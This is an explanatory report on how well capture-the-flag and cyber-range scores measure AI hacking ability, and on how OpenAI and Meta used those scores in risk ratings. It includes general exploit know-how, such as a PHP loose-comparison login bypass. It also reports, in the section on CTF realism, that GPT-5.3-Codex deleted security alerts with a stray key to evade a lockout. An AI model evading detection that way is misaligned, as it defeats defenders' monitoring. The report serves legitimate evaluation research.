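# Construct validity of aggregate AI cyber capability scores used in policy decisions

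## Construct validity and the range of cyber attacks

AI companies and governments rely partly on tests of hacking skill when they decide how to release, restrict or review AI models. Testers give a model a set of security tasks, record which ones it solves, and combine the results into an aggregate score, a single number or level that people then read as the model's "cyber capability". OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models' success rate on one kind of task had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. Most readers would conclude that the newer model is far better at cyber attacks. Whether they would be right depends on the score's construct validity, which is how far evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of some ability, for a stated use. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and intelligence, and researchers have since begun to apply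 it to AI.

OpenAI's figures are based on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security puzzles that end when the solver recovers a hidden string of text called the flag. A puzzle might be a small website with a deliberate flaw in its login page. Solving it often takes an exploit, a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised control or access. CTFs suit AI testing because a computer can check the flag. A cyber range is larger, a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a complete attack with many steps. Scores from either test matter most near a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a rule, such as added safeguards or government review.

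### Scores and the abilities behind them

Testers cannot observe cyber capability directly. They see which flags an AI system recovers or misses, and infer an ability that should also show itself elsewhere. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for an attribute that a tester postulates and assumes test performance reflects. They noted that some tests don't need a construct. An employer who wants to know whether a test with wooden blocks predicts good work can compare the scores with later work records, without knowing what the test measures. The work record is the criterion, an outcome outside the test that the score should predict. Other tests sample the thing the tester cares about, so the tester only needs to show that the sampling was fair. Construct validation becomes necessary when testers can neither compare scores with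 a criterion nor fairly sample what they care about.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) That correlation is enough to support a prediction about sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence, because X could equally measure academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to sustain. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole set of expected relations the nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in that network, and a test whose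 scores repeatedly fail to fit the network can no longer be said to measure the construct.

For cyber capability, the web might include the claims that more capable models find flaws in unfamiliar software, get further in simulated networks, and save skilled attackers time. It would also include factors that should make no difference, such as whether someone published a puzzle's solution before the model was trained. Testers can check each of these.

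Correlations with other measures can give a rough estimate of how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects what the test is meant to measure. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition does not involve knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, at least 36% is probably relevant. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%. This range is wide, but it is more useful than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid". *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) likewise describes validity as a matter of degree.

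Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this reasoning into a procedure in 1959. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* describes their design, in which a researcher measures two or more distinct traits, each by two or more methods. Suppose the traits are skill at attacking websites and skill at breaking encryption, and the methods are puzzles and a cyber range. The puzzle and range scores for website skill should agree, which would be convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence would be weaker agreement between website and encryption scores, even when both come from the same method. If instead the two sets of puzzle scores correlate closely with each other, and neither correlates with the range scores for the same skill, then the puzzles mostly measure general puzzle-solving skill rather than the two separate traits.

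*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists problems with statistical versions of the method, including ambiguity about what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. Cyber testing has the same ambiguity, because keeping track of a long task is both a feature of how a range tests a model and an ability that a real attacker needs.

### How a score goes wrong

Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), divided the threats to a score's validity into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out parts of what it is supposed to measure. A cyber test with no tasks that involve deceiving people underrepresents cyber capability if the construct covers everything an attacker might do. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons other than the ability being measured. Messick held that every assessment has both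 problems.

Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of undue easiness is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well. The AI counterpart is contamination, where test material or its solutions appeared in the model's training data. A history test, for example, is unduly difficult if its language is so hard that poor readers fail it. A skilled model may likewise miss flags and score poorly because its testers gave it clumsy tools or because it refused to help with hacking.

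Messick also warned that deciding what is irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". One example is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and produce while attempting a task. A bigger budget usually costs more money. Someone comparing two models' skill would want to remove any difference in budget, but a large budget is relevant to someone who wants to know what a well-funded criminal group could do with a model. Testers have to define the construct first, because they cannot tell from the data whether the budget is relevant.

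### Valid for what?

A test is therefore not valid in itself, and validity for one purpose does not automatically transfer to another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The joint testing standards of three American professional associations, as quoted by Shepard (2016) in *Evaluating test validity*, similarly define validity in terms of the interpretation of scores for proposed uses.

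A software company choosing between two models to search its own code for flaws needs only a fair ranking. A regulator who wants assurance that a model cannot help a criminal needs a low score to mean low ability, which is much harder to establish. Success is stronger evidence than failure, because a model that recovers a flag without having seen the solution has shown that it can do that task, while a model that fails may have lacked time, tools or willingness. The same 30% score can therefore be decent evidence for the company and poor evidence for the regulator.

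Michael Kane made the dependence on use explicit by treating validity as an argument, a chain of inferences from a test taker's observed performance to a conclusion and then a decision. For a cyber score, the chain has four main inferences, and the argument fails if any one of them does. First, the model returned the right string, so it solved the puzzle. This inference is usually strong, though it fails if the model found the flag by some accident of the test's set-up. Second, the model solved 60% of these puzzles, so it would solve about 60% of others like them. This depends on how many puzzles there are and how the testers picked them. Third, the model does well on puzzles, so it would do well against real systems. Most of the doubt is about this inference. Fourth, the model would do well against real systems, so the company should restrict it. This also depends on matters that no test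 of the model can settle, such as how well potential victims can defend themselves.

Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the last link should not be called validity, because the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether someone should use it for a given purpose. Messick had argued that meaning and use are inseparable. Cizek's separation has some merit in policy work, since a perfectly measured ability might still be a bad reason to restrict a model that helps defenders more than attackers. But a decision-maker needs an answer to both questions, even if only the first is called validity.

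Cronbach and Meehl held that until a test's predictions have held up, users may take suggestions from it to confirm by other means, but are not justified in basing final decisions on it. Messick argued that where checking scores against a criterion is impossible, the tester can rely more on other evidence, provided that the evidence as a whole still makes a compelling case. Messick's position is more workable for governments, which cannot always wait for complete evidence when they face a new model, but those that adopt it must say which evidence is missing.

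### One ability or a list of parts

Combining many results into one score also presupposes something about how the results and the construct hang together. In reflective measurement one underlying ability causes all the results. The usual way to write this is

x<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>η + e<sub>i</sub>

where x<sub>i</sub> is the result on test i, η is the ability, λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly that test responds to it, and e<sub>i</sub> is everything else that affects the result. If the "everything else" is unrelated from test to test, and all the quantities are on a standard scale, then the correlation between two tests must equal the product of their λs. Tests with values of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate 0.56. So the idea of a single ability makes definite predictions, and a researcher can find them false. The tests are also interchangeable. Leave one out and the construct stays what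 it was, although the measurement gets a little rougher.

In formative measurement the parts define the index:

I = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

with each w a weight that somebody has chosen. A consumer price index works like this. Rent and bread need not rise together for both to belong in it, and a statistician who drops rent has built an index of something else. High correlations between the parts would not vindicate such an index and low ones would not discredit it. Its defenders have to show that the list of parts is complete for the purpose, that they have measured each part well, and that the weights suit the use.

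An example from Cronbach and Meehl shows how much the choice matters. In an intelligence test with seven subtests, vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate, while reaction time, judging the midpoint of a line and telling two touches on the skin apart do not. On a reflective view, the last three do not measure the common ability, so the tester can drop them. If models' skill at deceiving people did not correlate with their skill at writing exploits, the same reasoning would exclude deception from "cyber capability". But if the construct is the damage that a model could help to cause, deception has to stay, because a company can lose its data through deception as well as through an exploit.

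Larger AI models do better at nearly everything, so two skills can be correlated across models merely because both improve with size. Kearns (2026) studied this problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using results from a public ranking, the OpenLLM Leaderboard. Standard factor models, which psychologists use to find the abilities behind human test scores, produced one dominant factor that seemed to be mostly a stand-in for model size, which has no equivalent in human populations. Kearns's alternative method assumes that size affects abilities and that abilities affect results, with some measurement error. This method removed the dominant factor, fitted the data better, and predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than methods that rely on size and raw scores. A table in which larger models beat smaller ones at every kind of hacking is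 therefore rather weak evidence for a single hacking ability.

Adding up results also lets strength in some skills make up for weakness in others. Messick gives the example of an algebra test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. A student who lacks a skill that calculus requires could still get a high total, but a profile, which reports each skill separately, would reveal the gap. Messick argues that a scoring rule should match the way the underlying processes combine. Skills combine in at least two ways in cyber attacks, and an average matches neither. When every step is necessary, the attacker's worst skill decides the outcome, and when there are several independent ways in, the best one does.

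Outsiders can investigate these matters only if they have results for each task, because they can't calculate any of the correlations above from a total score alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of task-level data makes the validity problems of AI benchmarks worse.

### What attackers do

Someone has to specify what cyber capability includes, whether they treat it as a single ability or a list of abilities. Attackers do very different kinds of work.

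| Target | Plain example | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finding a flaw in a web server's code and writing an exploit that takes over the machine | Reading source code and compiled programs; knowing how memory and operating systems work; getting round built-in protections |
| Networks | Moving from one infected office laptop to the server that holds a company's backups | Mapping an unfamiliar network; collecting and reusing passwords; planning over many steps; staying unnoticed |
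| Hardware | Working out the secret key in a payment card's chip from tiny changes in the power it draws | Electronics; handling measuring instruments; statistics; physical access to the device |
| Radio | Relaying the signal of a car key from inside a house to the car outside, so that the car unlocks | Radio engineering; signal processing; knowledge of wireless protocols; getting close enough |
| People | Telephoning a help desk in an employee's name and talking the staff into resetting a password | Background research; persuasion; a convincing voice or writing style; quick improvisation |

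One attack often runs through several rows. The telephone call yields a password, the password opens the network, and an exploit does the rest.

The first two rows are by far the easiest to test. A tester can run thousands of software puzzles overnight on rented computers, whereas a radio test requires equipment and a deception test requires people who have agreed to be its subjects. Ease of testing has no particular connection with importance to attackers, so a collection of tasks built around what is easy to run will tend to underrepresent the lower rows. This might matter less for a human candidate. An employer may reasonably guess, from experience with people, that a winner of hacking competitions could learn to use an oscilloscope. No comparable experience supports that guess for a language model, which may write excellent exploits but have no means of touching a circuit board.

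### Validity theory in AI testing

AI researchers more generally are also concerned about this sort of gap. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach and colleagues (2025) urged the field to borrow its methods from the social sciences. Two other works from 2025 are directly relevant to cyber scores.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of AI benchmarks justify their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks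 it used, how it scored them, and what its makers concluded.

Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Of the benchmarks, 61.2% aimed to measure a composite of several abilities, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The makers of 12.3% took all their test items from whatever was readily available, and the makers of another 27.0% took some of them that way. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers' judgments were also limited, because most papers had one main reviewer and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that two people reviewed (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

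For cyber scores, the more serious limitation is the choice of source. Bean and colleagues drew on conference papers, so they left out benchmarks that companies build and publish without peer review, and many of the cyber tests behind release decisions are of that kind. Their percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for cyber tests, though their advice still applies. Their eight recommendations include defining the phenomenon and saying what the test excludes, measuring the phenomenon's components separately, choosing tasks that represent its whole range, keeping some tasks secret to check for contamination, and studying the errors that models make. Studying errors is an easy way to learn what a score means. If most failed attempts end in a formatting mistake, for example, the test is partly measuring formatting.

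The other work begins from the claims people make based on a score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish claims about a criterion, which one can measure directly, from claims about a construct. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, saying that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a modest further claim about a criterion. Saying that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a claim about a construct, and it goes much further beyond the evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) draws from such cases the premise this literature shares, that stronger claims need more evidence.

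For hacking, the ladder might start with "the model solved 76% of these puzzles" and go up to "it would solve most puzzles at the next competition", then "it has expert-level cyber capability", and finally "it could break into a well-defended hospital". The same test result may support the lower claims well but the top one hardly at all. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a benchmark too narrow for a broad claim can still support a smaller one. They also note that the people who base claims on a measurement are often not the people who produced it. Their example from law is Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the higher class have more obligations, and if the benchmarks miss the actual risk, the classification gives a false sense of security. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey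 of safety testing, also cautions against basing policy decisions on benchmark results alone. It adds that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover too little of its subject.

Salaudeen and colleagues want evaluators to check, among other things, whether a score agrees with an established outside standard. This check is often impossible in AI safety. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies their framework to properties such as a model's awareness of its own situation, but omits the check because no accepted standard exists. Hacking scores are easier to check because attacks on real systems succeed or fail, and security teams keep records. The records are patchy, since victims conceal attacks and may not know whether the attacker used AI, and an imperfect standard can mislead as badly as an imperfect test.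 Even a very fallible standard can be a useful start, as Cronbach and Meehl illustrate with temperature, which people first judged by touch before finding that a mercury column behaved more regularly. Rough early comparisons between test scores and real attacks could similarly improve both the tests and the standard, if testers make them.

### Four questions for a cyber score

Anyone who wants to judge a decision that rests on a cyber score can put four questions to it.

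1. What did the testers sample? The answer should name the kinds of attack in the test and the kinds missing from it, and say how the testers chose the tasks. It should also say whether the model faced a hardened target, meaning a system with its production security protections switched on, or a simplified one.

2. What else moved the score? Contamination, the token budget, the quality of the tools and the model's refusals can all change a result while its skill stays the same. So can saturation, when models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

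3. What does the score predict? The best evidence is a criterion such as success against real systems. Results on a different kind of test come next, and a correlation with more puzzles of the same sort adds little.

4. What decision does it support? A result may justify extra monitoring without justifying a ban, and a high score can be good grounds for caution where a low score from the same test would be poor grounds for reassurance.

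## Capture-the-flag scores in company risk ratings

AI companies rate the cyber risk of their own models before release and use the rating to decide which safeguards each model gets. OpenAI and Meta have both used capture-the-flag scores as part of the evidence for these ratings. The conclusions such a score can support depend partly on how testers combine results from individual puzzles into a percentage.

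### From a puzzle to a percentage

Cybench, for example, is a public set of 40 CTF tasks. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the tasks from four competitions, choosing recent ones to limit contamination. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous group. Each task has a description of the goal, starter files and a program that checks the answer. The model gets a Linux computer with hacking tools installed. It issues a command, reads the output and issues another, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns.

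In one task, MOTP, the model receives the code of a small website whose login requires a username, a password and one-time passcodes. One file contains the username and password, both "admin". Another file checks the passcodes with a loose comparison, which in the programming language PHP treats the value "true" as equal to almost any text. A model that spots both flaws can log in by sending "true" in place of the passcodes and then collect the flag. The model's copy of the files contains only a dummy flag, so it has to attack the running site. It scores 1 for submitting the real flag and 0 for anything else.

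Competition organisers usually guess how hard their tasks are, but Zhang and colleagues used the time the first human team took to solve each one, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Of the eight models they tested in 2024, the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

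These percentages also depended on how the models were tested and scored. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and 17.5% when the researchers counted the best of three. When they gave it a more flexible way to operate the terminal, its best-of-three score fell to 10%, although the same change helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they split each task into smaller questions, OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share (46.8%), despite solving only 10% of the whole tasks. The researchers also cite a case of likely contamination from an older set of puzzles. Claude 3 beat the median human score on a competition's 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which were too recent to be in its training data.

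AI World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved roughly all of the Cybench tasks when it had 30 attempts at each, and that Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them at the first attempt. The strongest models have therefore saturated Cybench, less than two years after its makers said they intended it to stay relevant for years. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), describes this as a general pattern: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

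### OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI has its own collection of public CTF tasks, which an in-house expert sorts by the skill they require. The company now reports results only for professional-level tasks, which require chaining at least two exploitation steps. According to the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI runs each task 16 times and reports "pass@12", which counts a task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

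If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing is

pass@12 = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>12</sup>

A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts would therefore pass 72% of the time. If all the tasks were equally hard, and OpenAI scored both models this way, a rise from 27% to 76% would mean the success rate per attempt rose from about 2.6% to about 11%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true rates will be different, but an attacker who gets only one attempt should still expect to succeed less than 76% of the time.

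Part of the rise came from persistence. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can condense its earlier work and carry on after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI allowed it up to ten windows and named its improved handling of long tasks as one of the main causes of the better results. This gain is relevant to what the score is meant to measure, because an attacker using the model would have the same feature. But long trial and error is a particular kind of ability, and OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios, in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, that such brute-force attacks are easier to defend against. He said, "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

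An outside test of the same two models found no improvement. Irregular, a security lab that tests models for AI companies, gave them 41 challenges. According to OpenAI's published figures, GPT-5 solved 29 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26. Irregular did not make full use of the newer model's ability to work across several context windows, and its challenges differed from those behind the rise from 27% to 76%. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, but it fits the view that much of that rise came from persistence and relatively little from new technical skill.

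The starting figure of 27% may understate what the model could do. Palisade Research entered GPT-5 in elite CTF competitions, and in one of the year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human participants (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025). XBOW, a company whose AI system looks for security flaws in customers' software, reported that the system passed 79% of an internal benchmark with GPT-5, up from 55% with its previous models (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*). With GPT-5, the system also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time. XBOW was promoting its own product, so its figures deserve some suspicion, but they are consistent with OpenAI's warning, quoted by de Moor and Ziegler, that OpenAI's results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability".

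In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability. It cited the rise in CTF scores from 27% to 76% as its example of how quickly models were improving. A decision to prepare requires only that the score move in the same direction as the underlying risk, not that it measure the risk precisely, and the CTF results are reasonable evidence that it does move that way.

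### What "High" requires

High is a capability threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". There are two routes to this. The model could carry out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" without human help, or it could find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically. OpenAI may release such a model only with strong safeguards against misuse. (For the level above, Critical, it has committed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.)

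OpenAI's December announcement describes High differently, as including models that can either "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions or develop working zero-day exploits (which use a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers) against well-defended systems. Assisting a skilled person is a much lower bar than automating the person's work, so OpenAI has used the same label for two constructs, and a model could reach one without reaching the other.

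OpenAI chose what to test by reviewing past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It uses a separate test for each skill. The results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Test | Intended skill | What the model does | Scoring | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
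|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Finding and exploiting flaws | Recovers flags from puzzles | At least one success in 12 attempts | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Attacks known flaws in web applications, without a description of the flaw or the source code | Success rate of single attempts, over three runs | 87% | 90% |
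| Cyber Range | Complete operations | Carries out multi-step attacks on an emulated network | Share of scenarios with at least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

OpenAI acknowledges gaps in all three tests. CTFs follow pre-scripted attack paths and involve no phishing or false identities. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, although flaws in operating systems are often more useful to attackers. The Cyber Range has less clutter than a real network, and OpenAI says its scenarios don't yet represent a hardened target. The definition of High explicitly refers to hardened targets, so the tests underrepresent the most important part of the construct.

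These evaluations are also weak measures of consistency. OpenAI's experts consider the flaws in CVE-Bench relatively straightforward, so a high score shows that a model is reliable at fairly easy work. The Cyber Range has harder work, but its scoring doesn't measure reliability, because one success in 16 attempts counts as much as 16 successes.

### The decision on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI did not rate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max High, despite its 76% CTF score. Its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had the company's best CTF result yet, but OpenAI judged in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) that this model was not consistent enough to be High either. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although its CTF score was no better than its predecessor's. The CTF score was a condition for the new rating, but it can't explain why the rating changed.

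The CVE-Bench result also looks like a weak explanation. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI called the two models' performance comparable. Yet it had held GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of consistency, which it tests with CVE-Bench. If it applied a numerical cut-off to this score, the cut-off separated two results whose difference could easily be due to chance.

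The improvement is clearer on the Cyber Range, where the number of scenarios solved rose from 8 to 12 out of 15. In one of the newly solved scenarios, the model had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned, and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

But the percentage depends heavily on which scenarios OpenAI includes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI did not consider High, scored 81.8% in December, when there were 11 scenarios. Its score fell to 60% after OpenAI added four harder ones. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80% on all 15, slightly below the earlier model's December score, even though it passes 10 of the 11 older scenarios and the earlier model passes 9. Readers can work this out only because OpenAI published the result for each scenario.

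OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, and that it was applying the rating as a precaution. It reasoned that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient". By that rule, a model that fails any of the tests is not High. Passing all three removes OpenAI's usual reason for ruling out High, but doesn't show that the model has the capability.

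Failing the tests rules out the capability only if the capability requires passing them, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does. First, a model can meet the definition of High by either of two routes. A model that could find and exploit serious flaws automatically, but got lost in long network operations, would meet the definition and fail the Cyber Range. OpenAI answers that past incidents by either route required all three skills. But people carried out those attacks, and a person working with a model could supply the skill that the model lacks. Second, a failure may come from the test set-up, as XBOW's experience with GPT-5 suggests.

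There was also evidence against a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and it failed OpenAI's hardest scenarios on evading defences. These results would seriously weaken a claim that the model had definitely reached High, but they do much less to weaken OpenAI's actual claim that it couldn't rule High out.

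The rating's consequences were also moderate. Users had to log in to use the model's advanced cyber abilities, OpenAI monitored their activity, and people who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity. These restrictions inconvenience legitimate security researchers, but OpenAI can reverse them, so relatively weak evidence was enough to justify them. The earlier decisions not to give GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex a High rating needed better evidence, because OpenAI relied on near-misses to show that an ability was absent.

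OpenAI has since applied High-level safeguards more widely. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model to have them. By mid-2026 OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including the cheapest, so the label no longer distinguishes between them. When OpenAI previewed the strongest of the three, it acknowledged that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

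### Meta's comparison with similar models

Meta used CTF scores to reach the opposite kind of rating. Its Code World Model is a fairly small coding model, and anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) rates it "moderate", mainly because it did about as well as, or worse than, three capable open models on the same tests. Meta concluded that releasing the model would be unlikely to add meaningful cyber risk to what was already available.

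| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on cyber knowledge | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Cybench tasks solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Practice machines taken over, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's own exploit tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This kind of comparison requires less of a test than an absolute claim does. If Meta's 15-minute limit or its basic tools held all four models back equally, the ranking could still be right. But the ranking is rough, because with only 40 tasks, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, assuming the tasks are a random sample of similar puzzles. Takeovers of the practice machines can't be used to rank the models, because no model took one over in ten attempts, even though Meta described the vulnerabilities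 and supplied the answer whenever a model failed a step.

The best model also differs from test to test. Llama 4 Maverick did best on the knowledge questions and worst on Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b did the reverse. Four models are too few to establish much, but these results are poor support for treating knowledge questions and CTFs as measures of the same thing.

Meta lists "benchmark coverage and construct validity" first among the limitations of its cyber tests. It says that long attacks, cloud systems and awareness of deception are underrepresented, and that it did not test the models in a realistic corporate network with active defences. These gaps matter because the worst outcomes in Meta's framework are the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network and the automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software. Meta also did not try retraining the model for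 hacking, which anyone can do once the weights are public. The evidence supports Meta's modest claim that the model, as released, is not obviously more dangerous than similar open models, but it gives little indication of how dangerous any of the four could become.

Meta's report also presents the low Cybench scores as a sign of the limits of "frontier LLMs" in general. By May 2026 that conclusion was out of date, because the strongest closed models had solved nearly all of the benchmark's tasks.

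### Are puzzles a good proxy?

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) makes the case for using CTFs to assess "uplift", where a model helps a human attacker, because the puzzles correspond to separate technical skills that attackers need. For "autonomy", where the model carries out the attack itself, the lab's researchers think it essential to test complete attacks in more realistic settings. They add that well-chosen CTFs contain flaws found in real software, and that a suitable series of puzzles can imitate the stages of a longer attack. Zhang and colleagues had defended Cybench in much the same way.

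The argument is convincing on technical content. A careless comparison in a login check is a real type of flaw, and a model that can exploit it in MOTP can probably exploit it elsewhere. But uplift is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what they achieve without it, and testing a model alone in a sandbox doesn't measure that difference. Flag-only scoring makes this worse because it gives no credit for partial progress that a human partner could finish. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten challenges. No model captured a final flag in the preliminary runs, so the usual scoring would have given them all zero. With credit for intermediate steps, the best model completed 35% on average. The study excluded expensive models, so this figure is weak evidence about the strongest ones, but it shows how much progress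 a model can make and still score zero.

Puzzles differ from real attacks in other ways. A player knows that a solution exists, and Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench task to make sure it could be solved. A real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw, and has to judge when to give up. Most puzzles also isolate one skill, while an intrusion requires many. A model with a 76% chance of success at each of five independent steps would complete the whole attack about 25% of the time.

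Capture-the-flag challenges also lack defenders and any penalty for being noticed. Pass@12 scoring gives full credit for one success in twelve attempts, but on a company's network the first failure might alert the security team. One of OpenAI's Cyber Range scenarios does include a penalty, a temporary lockout for setting off too many alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many, then found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and captured the flag. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model failed the scenario. That fail is the final result, even though a capable intruder might also delete alerts.

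Some of the differences make puzzles harder than real attacks. Organisers design professional CTFs to challenge experts, whereas a criminal can try thousands of organisations and attack one that hasn't installed an update. A model that fails hard puzzles may still be useful for attacking poorly protected organisations.

How well a CTF imitates a real attack depends on the kind of attack. Someone looking for flaws in a program they have downloaded works on their own computer, where there are no defenders and a failed attempt wastes only time and money. A CTF imitates that work fairly well, except that its challenges are guaranteed to have a solution. It imitates breaking into a monitored network much less well, because there an attacker has to stay hidden. CTF scores are therefore better evidence about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the second route in OpenAI's definition of High,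 than about carrying out complete operations against hardened targets, the first route.

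## CAIBench and the question of a single cyber ability

If CTF scores predicted how models do on other kinds of cyber test, a company could run cheap puzzles and infer the results of expensive network exercises. Testing this requires giving several models the same varied set of tests and checking whether the same models come out ahead on each. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attempted this in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (October 2025). They work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes two of the models they tested, alias0 and alias1.

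### Five kinds of test

CAIBench combines existing benchmarks with new ones and sorts them into five categories.

| Category | What the AI does | Size | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle CTFs | Recovers flags from separate challenges | 23 basic puzzles ("Base"), 38 from Cybench, 27 on robots, 29 on penetration testing | Base 45–75%; Cybench 10–46%; robots 22% |
| Attack-and-defence contests | Attacks an opponent's server while protecting its own identical one | 10 machines | GPT-5 beat alias1 on 4 machines, lost on 2 and tied on 4 |
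| Cyber ranges | Breaks into simulated networks in several steps | 10 ranges with 14 challenges | 30–60% |
| Knowledge | Answers questions about security and threat reports | About 14,500 questions | 61–89% |
| Privacy | Finds and masks personal details in text | 78 annotated entries | Best score 0.46, where 1 is perfect |

The attack-and-defence contests last 20 minutes. A team earns 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user account can read, 200 for one that requires full control of the machine, and 13 for each round in which its own server keeps working. Unlike in ordinary CTFs, an AI therefore loses points if it only attacks or if it switches off its server to protect it.

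These are the percentage scores for the models with results on both main puzzle sets. CyberMetric is one of the knowledge tests, and a dash means there is no result.

| Model | Base puzzles | Cybench | Cyber ranges | CyberMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 46 | 50 | – |
| alias1 | 67 | 31 | 50 | 89 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 28 | 60 | 87 |
| alias0 | 67 | 14 | 30 | 88 |
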